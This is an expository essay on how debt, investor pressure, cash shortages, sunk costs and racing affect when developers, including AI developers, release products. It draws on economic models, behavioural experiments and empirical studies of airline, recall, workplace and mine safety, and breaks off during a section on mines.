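Companies often demand higher returns from new projects than their investors do. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* cites surveys in which firms required higher returns than their cost of capital would justify. Rapid trading in a company's shares doesn't show that its investors are impatient. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* points out that a trader who plans to sell next week still gains from a good long-term investment if the share price rises when the company announces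 it. Short holding periods may still do harm indirectly, by making prices more volatile and so raising the cost of capital.

### Debt

Suppose a developer can wait and earn 90 for certain, or release now and earn either 150 or 20 with equal chance. Releasing now earns 85 on average, so the owners of a company without debt wait. If the company owes 100, waiting earns the owners nothing, because the lenders take all 90. Releasing now leaves the owners 50 if it goes well and nothing if it goes badly, an average of 25, so they release. The lenders' expected repayment falls from 90 to 60.

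Jensen and Meckling (1976) compared owners in this position to someone playing poker with borrowed money who can lose only a small stake of their own. Economists call this behaviour *risk-shifting*. In their example, an owner promises lenders a safe investment, takes their money and then switches to one with the same average payoff but a much wider spread. The owner's shares rise in value by exactly what the lenders lose. The release example also has a net loss of 5, because the gamble has a lower average payoff.

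| Company owes | Owners' payoff from waiting | Owners' average payoff from releasing now | Owners' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 85 | wait |
| 30 | 60 | 60 | either |
| 60 | 30 | 45 | release |
| 100 | 0 | 25 | release |

The owners' choice changes at a debt of 30, although the company could repay up to 90 if it waited. Debt can therefore affect a developer's decision even when the developer isn't close to insolvency.

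But debt favours the riskier option, which isn't always the earlier release. Suppose instead that releasing a modest product today would earn a safe 90, while another year's work might produce a breakthrough worth 150 or a failure worth 20. The same loan would then make the owners wait, provided no payment fell due in the meantime.

The pressure can also last. According to *The Leverage Ratchet Effect*, shareholders won't voluntarily reduce the company's debt to its earlier level after a setback, even when that would raise its total value.

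Managers may be less willing to gamble than owners. Hirshleifer and Thakor (1992) showed that managers who want to build a good reputation tend to favour safe projects, which protects lenders and allows the company to borrow more. In *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets*, a company's long history of repayment can also eventually remove the conflict between borrower and lender, while new borrowers face the most severe incentive problems. Risk-shifting should therefore be easiest to find in young companies with large loans.

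### Harm beyond what the company can pay

A company is *judgment-proof* if it can't pay the full damages a court orders. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such a company ignores any damage beyond what it could pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000.

For example, suppose extra testing costs $4 million and cuts the chance of a $500 million accident from 3% to 1%. The testing prevents $10 million of expected harm, which is well above its cost. But a developer with $50 million in assets can lose at most $50 million, so the testing saves it only $1 million on average, and it would rather release without the test. The testing is worth the cost only to a company with more than about $200 million in assets.

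In Shavell's model, the poorest companies take no care, and above some level of assets care rises with wealth. This implies that a developer could become less careful as its cash runs down, even if it has patient investors and no debt. It also implies that raising money by selling shares can make a company safer, because the company then has more to lose.

The $200 million threshold assumes *strict liability*, under which the company pays for any accident it causes. Under a *negligence* rule, a company that took proper care owes nothing. Testing would then remove the company's liability altogether rather than only reduce the chance of an accident, so the threshold falls to about $133 million. But Shavell assumes that the court knows what proper care is, which may be hard to establish for a new kind of AI system.

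### Share prices and funding rounds

Shareholders can see that a company has launched a product, but they can't easily see how well it tested the product first. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) models managers who can raise this year's earnings by skipping an investment that outsiders can't observe. The following year, the company loses more than it gained. But investors use current earnings to forecast later ones, so the higher figure supports the share price today.

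Investors in the model know that managers do this and mark down reported earnings accordingly, so they are not fooled. A manager who stopped inflating earnings would still suffer the markdown, so no manager stops. Stein's formula gives the return that a hidden investment must offer before managers will make it:

1 + hurdle = (1 + *r*)/(1 − *π*) × (1 + *πα*/*r*)

Here *r* is the return shareholders require, *π* is the fraction of their own shares that managers act as if they will sell at today's price, and *α* is the weight investors give to current earnings in their forecasts. If managers never intend to sell, the hurdle is *r*. With *r* at 10%, *π* at 10% and *α* at 0.2, the hurdle is 47%. Managers would then skip testing that returns 40% a year, even though it would be an excellent investment for shareholders.

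Stein expects the problem to be worse when a takeover is likely, or when the company is short of cash and must soon sell new shares. It should be milder in start-ups, whose current earnings reveal little about their future. A money manager told Stein that analysts of high-tech start-ups joke that they don't worry about current earnings until those earnings turn positive.

By contrast, the economist Michael Jensen argued that financial pressure stops managers from wasting shareholders' money. He cited a finding that share prices usually rise when companies announce new investments. Stein replied that a high hurdle for investment would produce the same result, because only unusually good projects would clear it.

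Their dispute is hard to settle with company accounts, because managers would be least likely to cut the spending that accounts show most clearly, such as factories and equipment. At an AI company, short-termism could therefore reduce the quality of testing while spending on data centres kept rising.

#### Milestones

Start-ups usually raise money in rounds, and investors may make the next round depend on a milestone. Stein's model has no milestones, but its logic should apply to whatever investors watch instead of earnings, such as a launch date or the number of users.

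Suppose a company has nine months of cash and needs twelve to reach its own reliability standard. It would be worth 200 if it launched then and 120 if it launched now. With enough money, it would wait. If investors will certainly fund it after a launch but might refuse before one, it does better to launch now unless the chance of funding without a launch is above 60%. The cash deadline is enough to produce this result, even without debt or an unusually high required return.

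A milestone based on reliability would have the opposite effect. If the next funding round depends on 2,995 trials without a failure, the number needed to show 99.9% reliability, launching early doesn't help the company get the money. But the milestone also gives the company a reason to choose easy trials.

### Reputation and having something to lose

Reliability costs money now and earns it back later, when satisfied customers return. Suppose that cutting a month of testing saves 10 today and loses 15 in later sales. A company that expects to survive to make those sales keeps testing. If it could go bankrupt first, its owners may never receive that money, and cutting the testing becomes the better choice for them once their chance of keeping the company falls below two-thirds.

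Maksimovic and Titman (1991), in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality*, found that debt can make a company's promise of high quality less believable. But they also found that debt may make the promise more believable if the company's assets would sell for a high price in liquidation. One likely reason is that the owners of a debt-free company could let its reputation decay, then sell the assets and keep the proceeds, whereas if the company had debt, its lenders would be paid first.

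A valuable existing business can also make a company more careful. Suppose releasing early would gain a company 10 but carries a 5% chance of a scandal that destroys half the value of its other business. Releasing early is profitable on average only if that business is worth less than 400, so a start-up would take the risk and a large, profitable company would not.

The loss that matters is the future value a failure could destroy, so a developer that has already spent $10 billion on its only product may have very little left to lose. Reputation also protects people only from failures that customers notice and trace to the right company.

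### Predictions that evidence can test

Several of these mechanisms lead to earlier release, so a quick launch by a company under financial pressure doesn't show which one caused it. But their effects should appear in different places.

| Funding condition | Predicted release | Where to look for the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Investors require high returns | Sooner | Even in companies with ample cash |
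| Heavy debt | Sooner, if early release is the bigger gamble | Young companies that may not be able to repay |
| Few assets compared with possible harm | Sooner | Products that could do more damage than the company can pay for |
| Managers need a high share price soon | Sooner | Mature companies about to sell shares, in work that outsiders can't see |
| Next funding round depends on a launch | Sooner | Shortly before the cash runs out |
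| Next funding round depends on shown reliability | Later | Whatever the investors' tests measure |
| Valuable existing business | Later | Failures that customers notice and trace to the company |

Theory does not clearly predict whether a developer that has raised more money will release sooner or later. Selling more shares lengthens its runway and gives it more to lose, which should slow release, but it also brings in investors who expect a return. Borrowing the same sum also lengthens the runway but gives the developer a reason to gamble. The effect of capital intensity is ambiguous for the same reason. A correlation between money raised and speed of release would therefore be hard to interpret without knowing who provided the money and on what terms.

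### Why a sincere promise may not last

A developer under any of these pressures could promise to wait. In the debt example, the company would profit from making that promise if lenders believed it. Lenders who expect an early release will lend only 60 in return for a promise to repay 100. The owners then receive 60 from the loan and an average of 25 from the release, or 85 in all. If lenders were sure the company would wait, they would lend 90.

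The owners therefore have good reason to promise to wait, and they may mean it. But once they have the 90, they gain another 25 on average by releasing and nothing more by waiting. Lenders who understand this will offer only 60 from the start.

This problem is called *time inconsistency*. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that it can affect even a government whose goals never change and which understands the consequences of its actions. Suppose a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain and announces that it will not build flood defences there. People know that once the houses exist, the government will find it best to protect them. So they build, and the government pays for the defences.

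Patents are another of their examples. The prospect of a patent encourages people to invent, but once an invention exists, society would be better off if everyone could use it freely. A government that always chose what was best from that day forward would refuse the patent, and inventors who expected this would have less reason to invent.

Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness is not the cause, since the government in each example considers the whole future. People made their earlier choices based on what they expected the government to do. By the time it acts, those choices are in the past, and nothing makes it take them into account.

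A developer's promise to delay an unsafe product can fail in the same way. The developer benefits early, when cautious employees join and regulators decide not to intervene, but bears the cost later, when a nearly finished product fails its tests and each month of delay loses money. Breaking the promise then doesn't undo the benefits already received. The cost may also be far larger than anyone expected, and a product that would earn $100 million a month is much harder to hold back than one that would earn $1 million.

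Repeated dealings can help make promises credible, since a company that breaks one will struggle to get the next believed. But Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, notes that this can fail when someone has a "golden opportunity", a single breach so profitable that later punishment can't outweigh it. A developer could keep its safety promises through a dozen minor releases and break them for the one that matters most, so its record on the minor releases would be weak evidence of what it will do then.

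### Making a promise hold

A *credible commitment* is a promise that the promiser will still have reason, or be forced, to keep when keeping it becomes expensive.

#### Posting a hostage

Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, uses "hostage" to mean something valuable that a party forfeits if it breaks its word. In his model, a buyer orders a product whose supplier must first buy equipment with no other use. Suppose the equipment costs 10 and making the product costs another 30. By delivery, the product may be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the buyer, who is free to cancel. The supplier has to charge 50 to break even, because the buyer cancels half the time at that price.

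If the buyer posts a hostage worth 10, which the supplier keeps after a cancellation, the price falls to 40. The buyer then goes ahead whenever the product is worth more than the 30 it costs to make. After subtracting the hostages it sometimes loses, the buyer gains an average of 2 per order, so a company can benefit from giving others the power to punish it.

Raub says a hostage must be worth more to the promiser than the gain from breaking the promise. The owners in the debt example gain 25 by releasing early, so they would sacrifice a bond of 20 but not one of 30. A bond set when a company is small can become useless as the company grows. Raub adds that posting a hostage can also reveal information, because a developer that knows it won't be tempted to break its word risks little by posting one.

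The party holding a hostage may provoke or invent a breach to keep it. Williamson's solution is to offer something that the giver values and the holder does not. In his example, a king who loves two daughters equally would do best to send the ugly one. Similarly, if a developer had to pay its bond to a rival, the rival would have a reason to allege a breach. Paying the bond to the victims would compensate them for part of the harm, but could give them a similar reason. One critical summary of Williamson's *Credible Commitments* (1983), an earlier article on the same idea, objects that everything depends on whether the holder would carry out the forfeiture.

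Somebody must also decide whether a promise has been broken. Williamson quotes a 32-year coal contract in which the two companies admit that they can't foresee every problem. If they can't resolve a claim of unfairness within 60 days, they must take it to arbitration. A promise to wait until a product is "safe enough" needs a similar procedure. Otherwise, a developer that wants to release can decide for itself that the product is already safe enough.

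The developer can reduce the room for argument by fixing its response in advance. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can specify different responses to different events. A developer could commit to three more months of testing after one kind of failure and an indefinite delay after another. Such a rule makes a breach easier to recognise, but it still needs a penalty or an enforcer.

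#### Giving up control

A company can also give the decision to someone who doesn't profit from an early release. According to notes on adambrown.info about the work of Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, medieval rulers did something similar when they wanted foreign merchants to trust their promises. They encouraged the merchants to form guilds with their own rights. Trade grew after the guilds formed, which supports this explanation over the view that the guilds were simply cartels. But some of the guilds that survived later used their position to extract profits.

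An independent board with power over releases could likewise make a developer's promise more credible. It would do little good if the investors could replace its members during a dispute, or if the members owned shares. (Company charters differ greatly on such points.)

#### Keeping money in reserve

A cash reserve reduces the gain from breaking the promise. A company that burns $50 million a month needs $300 million to survive a six-month delay. With that much in reserve, it doesn't have to choose between releasing early and going bankrupt. Stein found that spare cash frees managers from having to impress the market, although by Jensen's argument it also gives them more freedom to waste money.

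Reserves have little effect on the other pressures. Investors who require a 30% annual return still lose $231 million in value when a $1 billion payoff comes a year late. The company may also spend the reserve on growth long before a delay, unless someone else controls the account.

#### Enforcement by outsiders

Courts and regulators can punish a broken promise, and customers, insurers and lenders can also make it costly. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) propose four ways for markets to restrain AI companies: insurance, audits, purchasing standards and investors' due diligence. They give the example of commercial property owners who made improvements such as new roofs after insurers raised their premiums.

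AI risks are harder to price because insurers can't easily inspect a model for weaknesses, and a fault in one model can cause losses at many companies that use it. Investors' scrutiny may also weaken when it is most needed. Tomei and colleagues value an investment at its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty, and they argue that this penalty shrinks during periods of hype. The expected return also leaves out harm to third parties unless someone deliberately includes it. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that market forces alone can protect society.

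Companies with few assets are also the least likely to buy insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's example, a person with only $30,000 who bought $100,000 of cover would spend seven-tenths of the premium on losses they could never have paid themselves. Governments can instead require insurance or a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to make companies more careful if the insurer can observe how careful they are, but less careful if it can't. Both requirements can keep some companies out of the market simply because they are poor.

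## Experiments on sunk costs, near-completion and racing

In the models above, money already spent doesn't affect the release date. Real people do let it influence them, and a popular explanation for a rushed launch is that the company had spent too much to stop. Psychologists have studied this tendency since the 1970s, but they have measured whether people keep funding a project, not whether they release it early.

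Reluctance to write off past spending can work against early release. Owners who can't bear to write off $5 billion may pay for another two years of testing, which a product with a reliability gap needs. The same reluctance favours early release only when there is no money for more testing, or when launching is the only way left to show that the $5 billion produced something.

### The plane that was nearly finished

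The best-known experiments come from Arkes and Blumer's *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). They asked 48 students to imagine running an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project is 90% complete, a rival starts selling a plane that does the same job and is much faster and cheaper to run. Of the 48 students, 41 said the company should spend the last 10% of the research money. Another 60 students considered whether to spend $1 million building such a plane, against the same rival, with nothing yet spent, and only 10 said yes.

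People were also more optimistic about a project when money had already been spent on it. When Arkes and Blumer asked new groups to estimate the plane's chance of financial success, the average answer was 41% for the nearly finished project and 34% for the one that hadn't begun. A manager who overrates a product's commercial prospects might also overrate its readiness, though the experiment didn't test that.

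Another question asked students to imagine they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 one for the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. More than half chose the expensive trip. Economics students who had covered sunk costs that semester did no better than psychology students who had never taken economics.

A weakness of the plane experiment is that the two groups faced different bargains. The first could get a $10 million plane for another $1 million, while the second group's $1 million bought only a $1 million plane. Arkes and Blumer noticed this and got the same result in a version where the unstarted plane cost $10 million, but those students had to spend the whole $10 million. Nobody without a sunk cost was offered a $10 million plane for $1 million, so some of the 41 who chose to finish the plane may simply have thought it was cheap.

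The closest parallel to early release in their article is an anecdote about a nuclear industry executive, who explained that the trick was to get plants under construction before opponents could challenge the licences, because nobody would stop them once building had begun. Here the sunk cost influences the people who must approve the product, and a developer could exploit their reluctance to waste money even if it didn't share that reluctance.

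### Nearness to the end

The first group's plane was also almost finished, which may have mattered to people more than the money already spent. Conlon and Garland (1993) varied spending and completion separately, and completion seemed to drive people's willingness to keep investing. Garland and Conlon (1998), in *Too Close to Quit*, repeated the work with experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students. Completion again mattered a great deal, and they found no sign of the usual sunk-cost effect. They argue that finishing a project can replace its original goal, such as making a profit.

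Evidence from real projects supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. In *Why Software Projects Escalate*, Keil, Mann and Rai (2000) surveyed auditors who monitor software projects. Some described a troubled project that had kept receiving money when they thought it should have been stopped or redirected, and others described one that had gone smoothly. Of the explanations the researchers tested, nearness to completion best distinguished the two kinds of project, classifying over 70% of each correctly. But the auditors were reporting other people's attitudes, and they knew which projects had gone badly. An earlier study by Keil and other colleagues also found that sunk costs mattered more than nearness to completion, so it isn't settled which matters more.

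Programmers' estimates of how much they have finished climb steadily to 90% and then barely move, a pattern software managers call the "90% complete" syndrome. Some projects have stayed at a reported 90% for half of their total duration.

It is easy to make the same mistake with reliability figures. If a car must complete 99.999% of its trips without help, then at 90% it is only one-fifth finished under the equal-work rule, although it sounds 90% finished. At 99% it is two-fifths finished. Under the tenfold rule, a car at 99% has had only about a thousandth of the work it will need. The gap can look nearly closed for years, and a completion effect could operate throughout that time.

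Whether that leads to early release depends on what a team regards as the end. Being close to the end should make a team keep testing if the end is a target failure rate, but make it want to launch if the end is launch day. The second view is probably more common, because a launch is much easier to see than a low failure rate.

### Who made the first decision

Staw (1976) had business students play executives who divided money between two divisions of a fictional company. They gave a division the most money when they had chosen it themselves and it had then done badly. Staw concluded that people put in more money to justify their earlier choice to themselves and others.

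This result has not replicated well. Keil and colleagues cite two early studies that failed to find the effect under very similar conditions. The *Knee-deep in the big muddy* entry in FORRT's replication database lists a failed attempt from 2021 and a mixed one from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support.

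Staw's idea nevertheless suggests that somebody else should make the later decisions. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon tested this in a working organisation and found that it reduced escalation under some conditions. This modestly supports giving an independent board power over a project that its founders started, although the test concerned continuing a project rather than releasing a product.

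### How large the effect is

*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) pooled 100 results. For decisions about whether to continue a project, the average effect was 0.44 standard deviations, which means the typical person who has already spent money is keener to continue than about two-thirds of people who haven't. The plane experiment, the most famous demonstration, had an effect of about 1.9 standard deviations, roughly four times the average.

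The results varied widely. In one computer game, players paid to sail to islands and then decided how long to dig for treasure. Most ignored what the voyage had cost. Studies that controlled for confounding factors found, if anything, larger effects than those that didn't, which makes it hard to attribute the whole sunk-cost effect to completion.

The sunk cost effect seems to fade with time for some decisions and grow for others. Arkes and Blumer sold theatre season tickets at randomly chosen prices, and people who paid the full $15 used more tickets in the first half of the season than people who got a discount. The difference had disappeared by the second half. Roth and colleagues found that the effect also faded in other decisions about using something already paid for, but that in decisions about continuing a project, it was larger when a long time had passed since the first investment.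 If that holds for companies, owners should find a ten-year programme harder to abandon than a two-year one, which helps a developer that needs patient owners.

Sunk cost is only one reason people persist with failing projects. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) reviewed the many causes that researchers had proposed over more than 35 years and compared the theories behind them.

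### When past spending is a good guide

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that it is often rational to consider past spending, because that spending can carry information, affect a reputation, or leave too little money or time for anything else.

A company that has worked on a product for three years without meeting a fatal flaw has some evidence in the product's favour. *Mnemonomics* (2011) proposes that people consider sunk costs because they forget why they started a project, and a large past investment suggests that their reasons were good. In its experiment, participants with limited memory were more willing to continue after spending more, while those without this limit tended to be less willing. Staff turnover could have an effect similar to limited memory in a long research programme. Reputation can also matter, because a company known for dropping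 projects will struggle to find partners for the next one.

The shortage of money matters most for early release. Suppose a start-up has spent $90 million of the $100 million it raised. It can't afford to begin a better project that costs $50 million, so finishing the old one may be the best it can do. If it spends $1 million a month, it has ten months to show a result. Past spending creates pressure to ship here, but only because it has left the company short of money. A company that had spent the same $90 million and still had $200 million would have no such deadline.

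We can distinguish the two explanations in real companies by looking at managers' decisions, which should depend on how much they have spent if they are biased and on how much cash they have left if they are short of it.

Investors can be reluctant to stop as well. Guler (2007) studied American venture capital firms, which invest in start-ups, and found that they became less likely to end an investment as the funding rounds went by, even when its prospects had worsened. She attributed this partly to politics inside the firms and pressure from other investors. Such investors give a developer a longer runway than a cold calculation would. (It isn't unlimited, as General Motors showed when it stopped funding the robotaxis of Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary, after spending billions on the company.)

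### Racing for a prize

Laboratory contests come closer to the choice between speed and safety. Studies cited in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) found that people in such contests often take more risk when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes nearly everything. The paper's own experiment is one of the few in which players repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development.

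They recruited people online, paired them up and analysed the choices of 338. Each player acted as a company in a technology race. In every round, players chose either Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever had gone further won a prize worth £2. The winner might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

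Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted a difference between the two higher levels but found none. Players' appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict what they did in the game either. The 10% group is hard to compare with the others, because the researchers added it later and 69% of its members were South African, against 23% in the 60% group.

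The rules may explain why the threat of a 90% risk had so little effect. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins. Even in the most dangerous version, that choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback, and it raises the player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99. Players could therefore benefit from one well-timed Unsafe choice without taking risks throughout the race.

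After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rival. In a regression that also accounted for race position and the player's own last choice, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. The effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance in the model they had planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout.

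The players could see each other's choices, and at least some of the time they seem to have responded to others' restraint by holding back themselves. This bears on the disagreement between Fudenberg and Koh and Tan. In Fudenberg and Koh's account, companies can stop because their rivals will see it and stop too, while in Tan's, rivals deploy regardless.

The evidence for the claim in the article's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than leaders did if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. But after players had chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimates suggest that leaders were slightly more likely to choose it again.

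Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show that racing makes people less safe than working alone. It also had no investors or cash deadlines, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

### From volunteers to boards

These experiments can show that a tendency exists and what triggers it, but not how strongly it affects company leaders' decisions. The racing experiment paid a bonus of at most £5, and most studies of sunk costs in projects use hypothetical scenarios in which no one's job is at risk.

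Experience may weaken the bias. Roth and colleagues cite one study in which accountants and MBA students made better decisions than psychology students, and another in which people familiar with the type of decision showed no sunk-cost effect. But the bank managers in *Too Close to Quit* were still influenced by how complete a project was. Roth and colleagues found only three samples of non-students with experience of economic decisions, and they advise against drawing conclusions about companies from studies of undergraduates.

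Larger stakes could change behaviour in either direction, since a founder with a fortune at risk has more reason to think carefully but also more to justify. In one experiment that Keil and colleagues describe, participants were more likely to continue a doubtful project when they alone knew its prospects and stopping would damage their careers. Both conditions are common in companies. Keil and colleagues add that employees often hide bad news from their superiors, who often ignore the bad news they do get. Even a board with no attachment to a project could then approve its release because nobody had passed on the test results.

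## Studies of product safety in firms under financial pressure

Airlines, factories and mines have reported their accidents to governments for decades, so economists can check whether companies become less safe when money is short. The stakes are much higher than in a laboratory game, but economists can't randomly assign companies to be rich or poor.

Bad managers can both lose money and cause accidents. An airline that schedules its crews badly may have high costs and tired pilots. Its losses and crashes would then occur together even if the losses didn't affect safety, and giving the airline more money wouldn't make it safer. Accidents are also expensive, so they may cause the losses rather than result from them.

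The better studies are designed to avoid this problem. Some compare a company with itself in good and bad years, which removes the effect of any failing that stays constant. Others use a gain or loss of cash that managers did not cause, such as one from a change in tax law.

### Airlines

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its previous year's operating margin, which is roughly profit before interest and tax as a share of sales. Using the previous year's margin keeps the cost of an accident out of the profits used to explain it. She also controlled for flight length, experience, foreign routes, flying in Alaska and the industry's improvement over time.

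Rose found that an airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 rather than 3.42 per million departures at the accident rates of the early 1980s. This estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. But when Rose compared each airline only with its own average, the estimated effect was larger and more precise. It should have shrunk if it only reflected lasting differences in management quality between airlines. The comparison can't rule out that an airline's management got worse, reducing profits one year and safety the next.

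The effect seems to come mostly from the smaller airlines, which had roughly 15–20% fewer accidents for the same gain in margin. The largest showed no clear effect. Rose suggests large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or the Federal Aviation Administration may watch them more closely. The difference between small and large airlines could be chance, because accidents are rare. The average airline in the sample had a fatal accident about every six years.

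To get more data, she also studied incidents, which are hazards such as near-collisions that end without serious harm. Between 1981 and 1986, each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4–8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines, but slightly more at large ones. These figures are less reliable because airlines have some choice about what they report. If struggling airlines report a smaller share of their incidents, the true effect at small airlines is larger than the measured one.

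Rose found no sign that accidents became more likely after the government deregulated air travel in 1978, so fiercer competition alone didn't visibly make flying more dangerous.

A later study found a different pattern, in which poorer airlines were not always more dangerous. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, Madsen examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their results were far above or far below their target. Every 10% deviation from the target, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. The risk was greatest near the target, perhaps because small savings could then decide whether an airline met it, while an airline far below its target would gain little from skipping a repair.

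Falling service quality can reveal cost-cutting long before anyone is hurt. *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (Phillips and Sertsios, 2013) found that airlines in financial distress mishandled more baggage and had fewer on-time arrivals. Quality was better during bankruptcy than during the distress before it. Pressure from creditors could explain this, because American bankruptcy courts hold creditors off while an airline reorganises. Bad management alone would not explain it as well, unless the bankrupt airlines also changed their managers. However, mishandled baggage is a weak guide to crash risk, because regulators set minimum standards for maintenance but not for baggage handling.

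### Debt and recalls

Product recalls are a closer parallel to early release than plane crashes are, because a recall usually means that a company sold a faulty product. In *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017) found that companies with more debt relative to their assets, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe.

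Debt might be a symptom of poor management here too, so Kini and colleagues looked at two events that cut cash flow across a whole industry, which no single company's managers could have caused. They again found that weaker finances led to more recalls. They also studied the financial crisis. A company that had taken out a five-year loan in 2003 had to repay or refinance it during a credit freeze, while one with a ten-year loan did not. Neither could have foreseen the freeze when it borrowed. Companies with more debt falling due when the crisis began went on to have more recalls.

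This finding is the nearest thing to direct evidence that a shortage of money puts faulty products on sale, and it fits Maksimovic and Titman's theory that debt can weaken a company's reason to protect its reputation. But a recall doesn't show that the company sold the product sooner than it otherwise would have, because cheaper parts or fewer inspectors on the production line would also lead to recalls. A company short of cash may also put off a recall, in which case the study would understate the number of faulty products.

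### Injuries at work

The most thorough attempt to separate the effects of financial pressure from those of management is a study of worker injuries. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Cohn and Wardlaw matched government injury records from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 companies. They argue that safety spending, which includes replacing worn parts, training people and stopping machines for repair, is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to prove to investors.

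In one study, when a company's debt rose by one standard deviation, injuries at its workplaces rose the next year by 5.6% of the average rate. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5%. These figures compare each workplace with itself over time. Past debt predicted injuries for at least two years, while future debt did not, which makes it less likely that the injuries caused the borrowing.

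Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but Cohn and Wardlaw no longer found this link when they compared each workplace only with itself. The safer companies were probably richer for some other reason, and good management is an obvious candidate. A study without this within-workplace comparison would have reported the cash result as evidence that financial pressure increases injuries.

They then looked at three events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety. For each event, they matched workplaces whose owners gained or lost money with similar workplaces whose owners did not.

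| Event | Workplaces affected | Change in injuries for a typical swing in cash flow | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits | Those whose owners had profits abroad | 8.7% fewer when cash rose | Weaker when matched within industries |
| Credit freeze of 2007–08 | Those whose owners had much debt due | 11.9% more when cash fell | Injury trends already differed beforehand |
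| Oil-price swings of the 2000s | Non-oil workplaces owned by oil companies | 8.4% fewer when cash rose | Only 19 companies affected |

The oil comparison is the cleverest. When oil went from about $25 a barrel to over $130, an oil company that also owned a chemical plant had more money to spend on the plant. The plant's managers hadn't earned that money, so their competence can't explain why the plant became safer. Each of the three comparisons has a real weakness, but they are nearly independent tests, because whether one event affected a company barely predicts whether the other two did. It would be quite a coincidence for a different flaw in each to produce the same result.

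Cohn and Wardlaw also estimate that each injury costs a company about $99,000, mainly through lost productivity and higher wages for dangerous work, though they advise treating that number with caution. If it is even roughly right, companies short of cash were cutting safety measures that would have paid for themselves. Similarly, a start-up with nine months of money may launch a product that would be worth more if launched later.

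Lenders can apply the pressure directly. A *covenant* is a condition in a loan, such as a limit on the borrower's total debt, and breaking one gives lenders a say in how the company is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplaces became more dangerous after lenders gained this control, and attributed the change to cost-cutting. Earlier researchers had mostly stressed the benefits of having lenders monitor managers.

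Filer and Golbe (2003), however, found that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations, which would fit Jensen's view that debt forces managers to run a tighter operation. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small and that the study did not compare each company with itself over time. They add that inspectors count broken rules, while a company can skimp on training or supervision without breaking any. These are good objections, and I would put more weight on the injury data, although violation counts, unlike injury data, don't depend on the company's own reports.

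### Just meeting the forecast

Financially healthy companies also face pressure to meet stock-market analysts' forecasts of their quarterly earnings. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) gives the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22% when it missed a forecast by one cent.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injuries at 868 companies between 2002 and 2011. Magelssen (2017) reports that companies that met or just beat their earnings forecast had injury rates about 12% higher than the rest, which either missed the forecast or beat it comfortably.

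Injuries were highest among companies that had just reached their earnings forecasts, much as Madsen's airlines were least safe close to their targets. This doesn't fit well with the bad-management explanation. If incompetence caused both poor earnings and injuries, injuries should be highest among companies that missed their forecasts. Caskey and Ozel also found heavier workloads and unusual spending cuts at the companies that had just reached theirs, the sort of hidden savings that Stein's model predicts. They couldn't observe managers' intentions, and some of these companies would have landed just above the forecast by luck.

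### When business is good

Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, found that American metal mines became less safe when they had more money, whereas the results so far suggest that more money makes companies safer. They compared three decades of world prices for 16 metals with each mine's injuries, quarter by quarter. No single mine has much influence on the world price of a metal such as copper, so when the price rises, the mine gets richer by luck.

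Mines become more dangerous when the price of the metal they produce rises. When the price rose by 1%, injuries and illnesses per full-time worker rose by 0.15%, so a 20% price rise would mean about 3% more. Inspectors also found more violations of safety rules, including more that they judged negligent or wilful. Longer hours and inexperienced new staff accounted for only part of the increase.

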